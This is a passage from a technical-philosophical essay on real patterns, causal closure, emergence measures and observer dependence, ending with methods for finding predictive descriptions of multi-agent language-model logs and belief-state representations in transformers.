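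A similar condition limits another of their results, that the energy of a magnet is closed when its spins flip one at a time. Rosas and colleagues assume that rearranging the spins leaves the energy unchanged, which is true when every spin interacts equally with every other but false in many magnets. In a ring of ten spins that interact only with their neighbours, for example, one down spin among nine ups has the same energy as a block of three downs among seven ups, because both arrangements have two boundaries between up and down. Flipping the lone down spin lowers the energy, but no single flip does so in the ring with three downs. Knowing the arrangement as well as the current energy therefore helps predict the energy after the next flip.

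The last case is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is on or off, and the strengths of the connections store several patterns. When the network starts from a damaged version of one pattern, it tends to restore the full pattern. Rosas and colleagues describe the network's state by a list of overlaps, one for each stored pattern. An overlap is 1 if the current activity matches the pattern, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The input to every neuron is a weighted sum of these overlaps. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for the network's next state, including the next overlaps, so they are closed. If a network of a thousand neurons stores five patterns, its five overlaps predict the next state as well as the states of all the neurons do.

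Some closed processes are of no interest. A part of a system that is pure noise is closed because nothing in the system helps predict it. If a system contains two copies of one process, each copy is closed too, and a list of closed levels would count both. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat two descriptions as equivalent if their epsilon-machines have matching states. The noise then counts as trivial and the copies count as one.

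### Two other measures of emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure called effective information, which is based on interventions. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often, and the effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state carries about the next one. By this measure, a macroscopic level is emergent if it has more effective information than the detailed level. In the three-state example, grouping a1 with a2 reduces the effective information from 0.25 bits to 0.07, so the grouped level isn't emergent.

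A different system does score higher when described coarsely. Three of its states lead to one another and to themselves at random, while a fourth always stays as it is. The effective information is 0.81 bits for the four states and 1 bit after merging the first three. But the experimenter chose the fourth state a quarter of the time at the detailed level and half the time at the macroscopic level. If they had chosen it half the time at both levels, the detailed level would also have scored 1 bit. The objection is that the apparent emergence comes from how often the experimenter picks each state, and that nothing about the system justifies picking them equally often.

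The second measure, which Rosas and colleagues proposed in 2020, splits the information that the parts of a system carry about its future. Some of it is unique to one part, some is redundant because several parts carry it, and some is synergistic, available only from the parts together. Roughly, a system can have emergent features if it contains synergistic information. Suppose two bits are chosen at random at every step, except that whether they match never changes. Neither bit alone helps predict the next pair, but together they show whether it will match.

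Researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and the amount of synergy depends on the definition. Suppose two unrelated bits never change, so each carries one bit of information about the future pair. If redundancy is defined by comparing only these amounts, there is one bit of redundancy, which leaves one bit of synergy. That would count as emergence even though the bits are unrelated. If the definition also takes into account what each bit's information is about, there are two bits of unique information and no synergy.

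### What closure adds to the earlier tests

McKenzie calls a level of description well defined if it has closure, which is a stricter requirement than Dennett's. Dennett counts both Jones's pattern and Brown's as real, and Jones can't learn from Dennett's test whether a Brown might come along with a better rule. He can learn this from closure, because if his variable is closed, nobody can make better bets on it by looking at the details.

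Most of Dennett's examples would fail this closure requirement, since anyone who could see the approaching debris would predict a glider better, and anyone who looked more closely at Ella might predict her better. This does not show that gliders and beliefs are unreal, because Dennett never claimed that predictions based on them are as good as predictions based on the details. Closure is not sufficient for a real pattern either. A series of fair coin tosses can be closed, but no description of a typical record is much shorter than the bit map.

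Closure gives Ladyman and Ross part of an answer to the complaint that macro-variables are indispensable only to people who can't keep track of every atom. In the Ehrenfest model, someone who tracked every molecule would predict the count no better than someone who knew only the count. The details are therefore dispensable for predicting the macro-variable, but this doesn't make the macro-variable indispensable, because someone tracking the molecules could always work it out from them. To show that it is indispensable, Ladyman and Ross also need their requirement about computing time. That requirement supports using the count here, since finding the probabilities takes 41 states instead of a trillion.

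Closure also helps with part of the padding problem. Attaching a fresh random digit to every value of a closed variable leaves its causal states the same, so Rosas and colleagues would treat the padded variable as equivalent to the original. But attaching the day of the week to temperature adds new causal states, because each day predicts the next. The combined variable would still pass the closure test, so Ladyman and Ross need their separate ban on redundant patterns.

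### Approximate closure

Exact closure is uncommon, since most ways of grouping the states of a Markov process give a summary that is no longer a Markov process. Real measurements are also noisy, and Rosas and colleagues point to algorithms for finding groupings that are only approximately lumpable. A natural measure of how far a variable falls short of closure is the information that the detailed past adds about its future once its own past is known:

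I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z)

This shortfall is zero under exact closure, and one could call Z approximately closed if the shortfall is small. How small it must be depends on the use. Suppose the device with the hidden coin toss displays the hidden result only 60% of the time and the opposite result otherwise. The shortfall drops from 1 bit to only 0.029 bits per toss, but someone who could see inside would still win an average of 20 pence for every pound they bet at even odds.

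The shortfall can also grow with the time span. Knowing about a hairline crack in a gas canister barely improves a prediction of the pressure one second from now, but the crack may determine the pressure next month. Anyone who calls a description approximately closed therefore has to specify how large a shortfall is acceptable and over what time span.

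## How much depends on the observer

An observer who decides how large a shortfall to accept, or which variable is worth predicting, influences which patterns count. Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Crutchfield disagree about how much, but they all assume that some patterns are real and others aren't. In his 2026 chapter, McAllister argues that nobody can make this distinction. If he is right, observers only choose the patterns they prefer from endlessly many that are equally real.

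### McAllister's case that every pattern is real

McAllister starts from the idea that we know about structures in the world only through the patterns they cause in data. He defines a pattern as any string that one can subtract from a dataset, and noise as the remainder. For example, the data 5, 9, 4, 8 are the pattern 5, 8, 5, 8 plus the noise 0, 1, −1, 0. They are also the pattern 100, 0, 100, 0 plus the noise −95, 9, −96, 8. Any string of the same length as the data will do, so every dataset contains every pattern, with some amount of noise.

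Scientists can find several patterns in one dataset. Oceanographers' measurements show that the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. McAllister (2009), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us*, gives a similar example from measurements of microwaves from the sky. Cosmologists find a constant background of about 2.7 kelvin, a difference of a few thousandths of a kelvin due to the Earth's motion, and much fainter ripples due to the uneven distribution of matter in the early universe. Those who study the ripples treat the other two patterns as noise.

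If only some patterns are real, there should be a way to tell which. McAllister accepts only criteria that don't presuppose what the world contains and don't depend on anyone's choices. A rule that noise must stay below 10% would fail, because someone chose the number. He argues that the criteria of Dennett, Ladyman and Ross fail too.

McAllister begins with projectibility. He argues that every pattern will appear in new data with some level of noise, so a pattern that "fails to project" has merely become noisier, and he sees nothing special about the earlier noise level.

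McAllister argues that economy of description is a poor guide to reality. He compares a pattern P, which some structure in the world causes, with a pattern Q, which nothing causes. At first P gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter could then rearrange the other causes at work so that P accounts for less of the data and Q gives the shortest description, even though P's own cause has stayed the same.

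He objects that the 2007 definition, by referring to physically possible devices, relies on current physics, which already assumes that certain structures exist. He also thinks that its ban on redundancy allows only one real pattern per dataset, and that the only reason for this limit is convenience.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are evidence of structures in the world. He reasons that because something caused the whole dataset, something must have caused each component of it. He also points out that scientists often find data in what others treat as noise. Astronomers used to ignore the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to find out how ozone levels had varied during the twentieth century.

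### Replies to McAllister

The step from the whole to its components is the weakest. Someone who spends £10 in a shop can write the total as £1,000,010 minus £1,000,000. The £10 has a cause, but nothing in the shop costs a million pounds. The million comes from the person doing the sum, who adds it and then subtracts it. An observer can introduce an arbitrary pattern into a dataset in the same way. Griffin's ozone lines, by contrast, were in the records whether or not anyone looked for them.

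Algorithmic mutual information captures this difference. The ellipsoid that describes the effect of the Earth's rotation shortens a program for printing the sea heights, while a string copied from an unrelated telephone directory doesn't. Most of McAllister's components would therefore not count as patterns in Suñé and Martínez's sense.

McAllister's argument about projectibility relies on a threshold that Dennett doesn't use. Dennett asks only for predictions that are better than chance. Suppose a pattern in a series of dots, half of them black, is wrong about 20% of the dots in one dataset and 30% in the next. By McAllister's definition, it has failed to project. But anyone who relies on it is still right 70% of the time, and an ideal code that uses it needs only 0.88 bits per dot instead of 1. The gain falls to zero when the error rate reaches 50%, a threshold that nobody chose.

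The error rate expected by chance isn't always 50%. If 90% of the dots are black, a pattern that places its own 10% of white dots at random will be wrong only 18% of the time, but it is useless. We should test instead whether a pattern reduces the uncertainty that remains once the overall frequencies are known. McAllister could object that this brings back a choice, since we have to decide what the predictor already knows. But once we specify this, whether the pattern adds anything is a fact about the process.

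He could also say that no finite record shows with certainty whether a pattern beats chance. A useless rule may get 52% of a thousand coin tosses right, and statisticians use a conventional cut-off to decide whether to take such a result seriously. This is true, but the cut-off only affects when we accept that a pattern beats chance.

McAllister also argues against prediction by imagining a dataset U that contains every observation anyone ever makes. U leaves nothing to predict, and it contains every possible pattern, so he thinks the order in which we made and checked our predictions can't matter. But within U, compression would still distinguish a short rule that saves millions of bits from a string that takes as many bits to state as it saves. Ladyman would add that U leaves out what would have happened in experiments that nobody ran.

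The argument about P and Q concerns the *best* compression, whereas Dennett only requires a description to be shorter than the bit map. With extra noise in his frames, the bar-code rule saves fewer bits and another rule may save more, but both patterns are real by his test as long as each still saves some. Ladyman and Ross require a pattern to carry information about at least one dataset, so a pattern that does this for a clean record still meets the requirement if it fails on a noisy one.

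McAllister's bogus pattern, Q, is also hard to construct. If the experimenter arranges the causes so that the data follow Q, the arrangement causes Q, and Q is a real feature of that experiment. If the data follow Q by luck, new data probably won't follow it when somebody repeats the experiment.

Ladyman and Ross's 2007 definition allows a dataset to contain more than one real pattern. It excludes a pattern only if something simpler can fully replace it. Nobody can calculate the tides from the ellipsoid or the ellipsoid from the tides, so neither makes the other redundant. McAllister is right that Ladyman and Ross rely on physics to judge which devices are possible, and a mistake in physics could lead them to misjudge which patterns are real. But they never accepted his rule that an account of what exists must begin without any science.

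Ladyman's favourite test is agreement between independent kinds of data. In the 2026 chapter, McAllister sets this test aside and refers readers to his earlier papers. In his 2009 paper, he argues against a related appeal to background knowledge. Someone who expects all samples of lead to melt at the same temperature, because samples of other elements do, is relying on a pattern in earlier data, and we can ask why that pattern should be real. He could extend this argument to agreement by pointing out that if every dataset contains every pattern, any two datasets agree on all of them.

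In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading answers McAllister's earlier papers with a comparison to Newton's first law. A physicist can choose any body as the standard of unforced motion and invent forces to explain how everything else moves. The law still has content because it is a fact about the world that some choices lead to simple forces between bodies. Similarly, anyone can split data into pattern and noise however they like, but only some patterns, which Brading calls robust, reappear when scientists repeat the measurement or make it in a different way.

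This is a good reply, because agreement at low noise isn't guaranteed. Brading adds that different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests. Robustness therefore supports several patterns and doesn't single out one true structure of the world.

McAllister denies that he is a relativist, because he thinks all structures exist for all observers, who only select from them. For example, human eyesight suits objects about a metre across, and someone with finer vision would pay more attention to the bumps on a tabletop. But if every pattern is real, calling one real no longer helps anyone decide whether to bet on it. Scientists would still have to separate the patterns that predict better than chance from the rest, and Dennett wanted to use the word "real" mainly to make that distinction.

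### The instrument

Even when a pattern clearly exceeds chance, its strength may depend on how the observer records the data. Suppose an instrument observes the golden mean process, in which no two 0s are adjacent, and records a 1 for each neighbouring pair of symbols that contains a 0 and a 0 for every other pair. The sequence 1101011101 then becomes 011110011. Because every 0 in the original belongs to two pairs, the new record follows the even process, in which 1s come in runs of even length.

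The excess entropy rises from 0.252 bits to 0.918. Each new symbol depends on two of the original ones, so the last symbol of the recorded past and the first symbol of the recorded future both depend on the same original symbol. That symbol is a 0 one-third of the time, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. Given that symbol, nothing earlier in the golden mean process helps predict what follows, so the recorded past and future share exactly 0.918 bits.

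The new record contains all the information in the old one. Each 0 in the new record stands for the pair 11, and an observer can work out the other symbols in both directions from there. The entropy rate and the statistical complexity stay the same. But the new record has a much higher predictive efficiency, so an observer who compared the two records without knowing their origin would think one process was far more predictable than the other.

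In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi warn against confusing the complexity of a process with that of the apparatus used to observe it. In this example, the apparatus has to remember one symbol to report on a pair. They were criticizing thermodynamic depth, Lloyd and Pagels's measure of the uncertainty about the sequence of macrostates that led to the present one. An observer can make the depth zero by putting everything into a single macrostate, or as large as they like by treating one state as n equally likely states, which adds an amount proportional to log n.

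Crutchfield and Shalizi replace these arbitrary macrostates with causal states. The observer can no longer invent distinctions among pasts, but still has to choose what to measure. In their example, a number x between 0 and 1 becomes 4x(1 − x) at each step, and the instrument reports only whether x is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the record is statistically identical to fair coin tosses and has one causal state. With the threshold at about 0.854, it matches the output of Crutchfield's source, which has two hidden states but infinitely many causal states.

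Here the entropy rate gives a reason to prefer the first instrument. Its record has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step and the second's has only about 0.68, so the second instrument misses almost a third of the information that the system produces. Entropy rate gives no reason to prefer either the golden mean record or the even record, because both keep all of the information. The choice between them depends on what the observer wants to predict.

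### The reference language

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant can be large. In a language where the single letter Z prints one particular record of a million coin tosses, that record has a very short description and so contains a pattern by Dennett's test, though in an ordinary language it almost certainly doesn't. The theorem still holds because the constant includes the length of a compiler between the two languages, which has to contain the million tosses.

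Suñé and Martínez mention this worry in a footnote and accept Petersen's answer, based on Li and Vitányi's standard textbook, that the bias is negligible if the universal machine that runs the programs is small enough. A machine with the million tosses built in isn't small. The size of a machine also depends on the language used to describe it, but an observer who wanted to defend Z would have to build the tosses into each further language too.

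A better answer is to test the language by prediction. The observer has to build it before seeing the next million tosses, and Z won't shorten the description of those. A language that shortens new data has captured something about the process that produces them.

This doesn't help much with a single short record. For a frame of 900 dots, the constant may exceed the frame's own 900 bits. Two people using different but sensible languages could then disagree about whether the frame has a pattern. If neither of them will see any more data, it is hard to say what would make one of them right.

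*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that, for any formal system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. For typical machines, L is no more than a few thousand bits. Finding a short program for a long string proves that the string has a pattern. But nobody can prove that a particular record of a million coin tosses has no pattern, even though almost all such records have none.

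### Computing limits

Finzi and colleagues want to measure how much structure an observer can learn in a limited amount of time. They take all the programs that can calculate the probability of the data, and produce samples like them, within a time limit T. They then choose the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. Finzi and colleagues call the first term, the length of the chosen program, the epiplexity of the data X, which is meant to measure structure. They call the second term, the average number of bits needed to encode X using that program, its time-bounded entropy, which is meant to measure what looks random to that observer. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while an alternating sequence has very little of either.

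A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose it turns a secret seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all of the roughly 10^77 seeds, and would find only 256 bits of randomness in the output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer whose computing time grows only polynomially with the seed's length. The output's epiplexity is close to constant, so such an observer can learn almost nothing from it. The result relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that secure generators exist.

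Dennett would count this output as patterned because it can be compressed to the generator and the seed, even though nobody who lacks the seed can feasibly predict the next bit better than chance. Ladyman and Ross can also count the pattern as real, because a device that contains the seed is physically possible. In Crutchfield's terms, the generator has an entropy rate of zero and a statistical complexity of up to 256 bits, but an analyst who estimated a machine from its output would get a model of a fair coin.

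Limited computing power can also make a pattern more useful. In the Game of Life, only an observer who can't compute every cell needs to learn about gliders. Finzi and colleagues conclude that such an observer can learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains. They make the same point about AlphaZero. Its training started with only the rules of a board game and a short algorithm, but produced a much larger model that plays at a superhuman level.

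Whether the gliders are worth describing separately depends on the observer. The observer doesn't invent them, though, because someone with unlimited computing power could still find them on the grid.

How much there is to learn also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a deterministic program that simulates financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to learn how crises develop. Giving it the simulator's code may sharply reduce the amount left to learn. The code for a secure pseudorandom generator, by contrast, is no help without the seed.

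The order of the data can matter too. In Shannon's theory, a text has the same total information forwards and backwards, but Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right. They attribute such differences to calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

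Finzi and colleagues write that information is "observer dependent", but by their definition two observers with the same time limit, data and reference machine get the same epiplexity, whatever their opinions. In practice, Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they train neural networks and estimate the epiplexity from how the networks' errors fall during training. The estimate may therefore depend on the type of network as well as on the computing budget.

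### Classical and quantum memory

An observer also needs memory to store the causal state. *The Ambiguity of Simplicity* (Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2016) compares ordinary memory with quantum memory, using chains of spins that interact only with their immediate neighbours. The last spin is enough for prediction, so there are two causal states, one for up and one for down.

An ordinary memory keeps the two states completely distinct, even if they lead to almost the same predictions. A quantum memory can make them overlap, so that no measurement can always tell them apart. If p is the chance that an up spin follows an up spin, and q is the chance that a down spin follows a down spin, Aghamohammadi and colleagues store the two states as

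|σ₁⟩ = √p |↑⟩ + √(1 − p) |↓⟩

|σ₂⟩ = √(1 − q) |↑⟩ + √q |↓⟩

The closer the predictions, the more the states overlap and the less memory they take. The quantum counterpart of the statistical complexity, C_q, is the entropy of this mixture of overlapping states. It can't exceed Cμ or fall below **E**.

For the coupling and magnetic field in their main example, their formulas give the following values at three temperatures, in units set by the strength of the coupling:

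| Temperature | Classical memory, Cμ (bits) | Quantum memory, C_q (bits) | Excess entropy, **E** (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.121 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.265 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.079 | 0.028 |

Heating the chain from a temperature of 2 to 5 increases the classical memory and reduces the quantum memory, so the cooler chain is simpler by the classical measure but not by the quantum one. A better quantum encoding couldn't remove this conflict, because any encoding of the cooler chain needs at least 0.133 bits, while the hotter one already needs only 0.079.

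Physicists have also observed such a reversal in the laboratory, storing the causal states in the polarisation of single photons (*Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity*, 2017).

Aghamohammadi and colleagues prove that if any process needs less quantum memory than classical memory, the two measures must rank some pair of processes in opposite orders. Suppose a process x needs 3 bits of classical memory but only 1 bit of quantum memory. For every amount of memory, some process needs exactly that amount by both measures, so we can choose a process y that needs 2 bits by both. Then x is more complex than y by the classical measure but simpler by the quantum one.

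*The ambiguity of simplicity in quantum and classical simulation* (2016) suggests that appeals to simplicity in physics "may be fundamentally subjective", because classical and quantum measures can rank the same processes differently. *The classical-quantum divergence of complexity in modelling spin chains* (2015) similarly concludes that complexity depends on the observer. But the first paper's proof works for any two measures that can take the same range of values, agree on at least one process for each value, and differ somewhere, so it has little to do with quantum mechanics. Excess entropy and statistical complexity also meet these conditions, and nobody concludes from their different rankings that either is subjective.

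Quantum memory avoids a defect of the classical measure. The coin that repeats its last result 51% of the time needs a full bit of classical memory, but only about 0.0015 bits of quantum memory. Both memories give exactly the same predictions, so choosing between them changes how much memory is needed to use the pattern, but not the pattern itself.

### Subjective patterns and patterns that are hard to see

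A pattern would be subjective if two people with the same data, knowledge and resources could disagree about whether it was there without either being wrong. Computing limits don't make patterns subjective in this sense. They can hide the pattern in a pseudorandom series or make it worthwhile to learn about gliders, but they do so for anyone who has the same limits. The choice of instrument changes which process the observer records, but the patterns in each record are a matter of fact. The type of memory affects only which of two processes counts as simpler.

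The choice of language comes closest to making a pattern subjective, but only when the record is short and isolated or the pattern's description is barely shorter than the bit map. Dennett's test is vulnerable to this problem because his frames are short. His footnote about general systems of description rules out private names for frames, but it doesn't specify which general system to use. He could accept that there is no answer to whether a pattern exists in borderline cases, since he already treats the choice between successful descriptions as practical. In all other cases, he can maintain that the pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it.

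Ladyman and Ross try to remove actual observers by asking what any physically possible device could do. This deals well with limited eyesight and computing power, and it lets quantum devices count along with ordinary ones. It doesn't fully solve the problem of language, because logical depth is defined by the running time of a program on some reference machine, and the laws of physics permit many such machines. Changing the machine might reverse which of two patterns of nearly equal depth is deeper, and then it would be unclear which one made the other redundant.

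Crutchfield avoids the problem of language by defining causal states in terms of probabilities rather than programs. Once the observer has chosen what to measure and wants to predict all of its future, the causal states are fixed, and a quantum memory uses the same ones. The observer therefore mainly contributes the choice of instrument. Crutchfield and his co-authors give the observer a larger role when they suggest that simplicity itself may be subjective. Their results support the weaker conclusion that whether one process is simpler than another depends on the kind of memory used.

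## Finding predictive descriptions of interacting AI systems

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where language models exchange messages and act on them. The log of such a group records every message and action, so an analyst can use it as the bit map against which to compare shorter descriptions. Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Crutchfield didn't explain how to analyse these logs, so the analyst has to work out a method from their definitions.

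### Ascribing goals and testing them on new logs

Suppose ten agents each have a queue of tasks. At every step, each agent does a task, passes one to another agent, asks a question or waits. If the four actions are equally common and the analyst knows nothing else, each action takes two bits to record.

Following Dennett, the analyst ascribes a goal to one agent, such as keeping its own queue short, and predicts what an agent with that goal would do. If the prediction is right 70% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over the other three actions, an ideal code needs about 1.36 bits per action instead of 2. Ascribing the goal therefore saves about 640 bits over 1,000 steps. The goal picks out a real pattern if the analyst can state both the goal and the rules for turning it into predictions in fewer bits than it saves. The analyst can also ascribe a goal to the whole group, such as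 clearing every queue, and count the saving on all ten agents' actions. Dennett could accept both descriptions as real, as he did with Jones's and Brown's.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, recommends a similar approach for AI safety. Instead of arguing about whether a system is an agent, people should ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objects that a good record covers only the circumstances somebody has observed. Arguments about AI risk concern what a system will do in circumstances unlike any of these, and the record alone gives no reason to expect the ascribed goals to keep predicting well. jbkjr replies that one can require the predictions to hold in new situations too, but grants that anyone who expects this has to make assumptions about how the system works inside.

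Ladyman and Ross require patterns to be projectible. To test for this, the analyst chooses a description using some of the logs and scores its predictions on others, preferably with new tasks and prompts. To check for redundancy, the analyst then adds the ten individual goals to the group goal and keeps them only if they improve predictions on the new logs, because the group goal alone is simpler. Computing time also matters, and a group description saves none if using it means simulating all ten agents.

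An analyst can compare only the descriptions that people have thought of, but Ladyman and Ross's definition refers to any description a physically possible device could use. A description that survives the comparison therefore counts as real only provisionally.

### Agents as input-output machines

Another commenter on jbkjr's post, Chris Leong, gives the example of a metal ball that someone moves with a magnet. The ball may seem to have goals, but it isn't an agent on its own. An AI agent that only passes on a coordinator's instructions could look purposeful for the same reason.

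An epsilon-machine built from the agent's outputs can't reveal this, because it has no place for inputs. In 2015 Barnett and Crutchfield extended the method to epsilon-transducers, which do. Two histories of inputs and outputs, h and h′, belong to the same causal state of a transducer if, for every possible sequence of future inputs,

Pr(future outputs | future inputs, h) = Pr(future outputs | future inputs, h′)

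For example, suppose an agent always repeats the message, 0 or 1, that it received one step earlier. If its partner chooses messages by tossing a fair coin, the agent's outputs look like coin tosses too. The epsilon-machine for these outputs has one state and an entropy rate of one bit. The transducer has two states, one for each last message, and predicts the next output with certainty. It also remains correct if the partner starts alternating between 0 and 1, while the epsilon-machine doesn't. But the analyst needs a log with varied inputs. If the partner only sent 1s, the log contains no evidence about how the agent responds to a 0.

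When agents respond to each other, each one's outputs are the other's inputs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in feedback* that any joint record of two series can be described as two transducers connected in this way. Being able to describe a record like this is therefore no evidence that two agents produced it. For example, one could split a single agent's text into its odd- and even-numbered words and describe the two series as a conversation.

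The split matters because it reduces the number of probabilities an observer has to track. An observer who can't see the agents' memories has to keep a probability for each combined state the agents might be in. Suppose the first agent has three possible memory states, and the second has three memory states and three possible actions. Together these make 27 combinations, which take 26 probabilities to describe because the probabilities sum to one. If the observer can treat the agents separately, ten are enough, with two for the first agent and eight for the second.

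Ehrlich and colleagues show that an observer who sees all the actions can keep the two sets of probabilities separate at every step if the agents' starting states are uncorrelated. Copies of one model may not meet this condition. If the observer doesn't know which of two habits the model has, anything that reveals one copy's habit also reveals the other's.

### A million joint actions

Estimating any of these machines takes data, and the amount needed grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible joint actions at every step. Estimating a probability to within five percentage points takes about 400 examples. An analyst would therefore need more than 400 million steps to learn how the group's next joint action depends on its current one, even if all the joint actions were equally common.

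Suppose the analyst instead uses one macro-variable that records whether the queues as a whole are growing, steady or shrinking. With three values, five steps give only 243 possible histories, so a log of 100,000 steps would contain about 400 examples of each, on average.

| What the analyst records at each step | Possible values | Possible histories over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's action | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
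| How many agents took each action | 286 | about 1.9 × 10^12 |
| A three-valued macro-variable | 3 | 243 |

Counting how many agents took each action means treating them as interchangeable, like the molecules in the Ehrenfest model. This loses useful information if the agents have different instructions or talk to different partners.

Choosing a three-valued variable is very hard, though the work after that is fairly easy. The number of ways to assign three values to the joint actions has about 500,000 digits, so the analyst can't try them all and has to pick a few candidates using knowledge of the task. Crutchfield's method can't correct a poor choice, because it finds the best predictor of whatever variable it is given. An analyst who tests a thousand useless candidates at the usual 5% level should expect about fifty to pass, so any candidate that passes needs a further test on new logs.

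Testing for closure would show whether the chosen variable leaves out anything that helps predict it. But a full test needs the joint history of all ten agents, which the analyst can't estimate. The analyst can instead add one detail at a time, such as a particular agent's last action, and check whether the variable becomes easier to predict. If it does, the variable isn't closed, but if it doesn't, some other detail or combination of details might still help.

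### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of agents have any structure beyond that of their members. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

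Agents that all reason in the same way tend to fail at this game. If the target is 125 and all ten guess 12, the total is 120. If they all then guess 13, the total is 130, and they can alternate between the two guesses forever. To succeed, they have to respond differently from one another to the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, job and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

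One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group's error (the total minus the target) predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do:

S = I(error now; next error) − Σ I(one agent's guess now; next error)

The sum includes all ten agents. A positive score suggests that the combination of guesses contains some information about the next error that no single guess contains. Riedl reduced each quantity to two values, high and low, because the records were short.

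A group can be predictable even when its score is negative. If ten identical agents alternate between guessing too high and too low, the current error gives one bit of information about the next error, but so does each agent's guess. S is then 1 − 10 = −9, although a two-state machine predicts the group perfectly. The measure is therefore a poor guide to groups of near-identical agents, whose shared behaviour may be the easiest to describe.

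Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same record. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significantly high score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining all 600 tests gave a very strong result, but the method used can give great weight to a few extreme groups. The typical score was also slightly higher than in the shuffled records with all three prompts. This is some evidence of a weak tendency across many groups, but an analyst with only one group's log would usually not detect it.

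Another measure looks for synergy between pairs of agents, meaning information about their joint future that neither guess provides alone. It was significant in 32% of groups. Which prompt produced it depends heavily on the analysis. With three values per quantity instead of two, Riedl's controls gave these p-values:

| Prompt | After removing steady trends over time | After removing what simple midpoint-guessers would do |
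|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the comparison with midpoint-guessers stricter because it removes the effects of agents separately following the same feedback. That is reasonable, but the two controls lead to opposite conclusions, so the synergy results are a weak basis for preferring any prompt.

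The prompts most clearly affected how predictable the group was. When agents had to think about the others, three agents' current guesses together gave clear information about the group's next error, but with the other two prompts they gave almost none. The third agent added little to the best pair, so the pattern was fairly simple. An analyst could use it to predict the group, but only for this prompt and game. The games were also short, and 23% ended before the tenth round.

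Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Agents using one of them, Qwen3, often reasoned in circles without settling on an answer when feedback seemed contradictory. For example, an agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, which can happen if the other agents have changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

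### Predictive states inside transformers

Riedl chose the group's error as the macro-variable in advance. A neural network trained to predict a log must instead learn useful summaries of the past, which an analyst might be able to read from the network. Several studies have looked for such summaries in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The summaries they look for are belief states, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a source's hidden states after seeing its output so far. In Crutchfield's source with two hidden states, the probability of the second state is 0 just after the source outputs a 0, then 1/2 after one 1, 2/3 after two 1s in a row and 3/4 after three. Pasts that lead to the same belief state give the same predictions, so they belong to the same causal state.

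In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources whose hidden states they knew. One source had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the correct beliefs, and recovered the fractal. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the regression wasn't forcing the data into the expected shape.

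Another source produced two random bits, followed by a bit showing whether they differed. For this source, some belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network represented these states differently, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). In this respect, the network's representations resemble causal states, which must predict the entire future.

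These distances could help an analyst simplify a model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that pasts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions. Merging these pasts would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six ready-made language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. The models had never trained on these sources, but they still formed belief states about them. A linear map of a model's activity recovered these belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Intervening on this part of the activity also changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

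The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as predictions based on only the last three to five letters, so its activity contained information that its predictions didn't fully reflect. Balcells and colleagues also selected sources that the models could predict well. Their results therefore don't show how often a language model would form a good summary of an arbitrary log.

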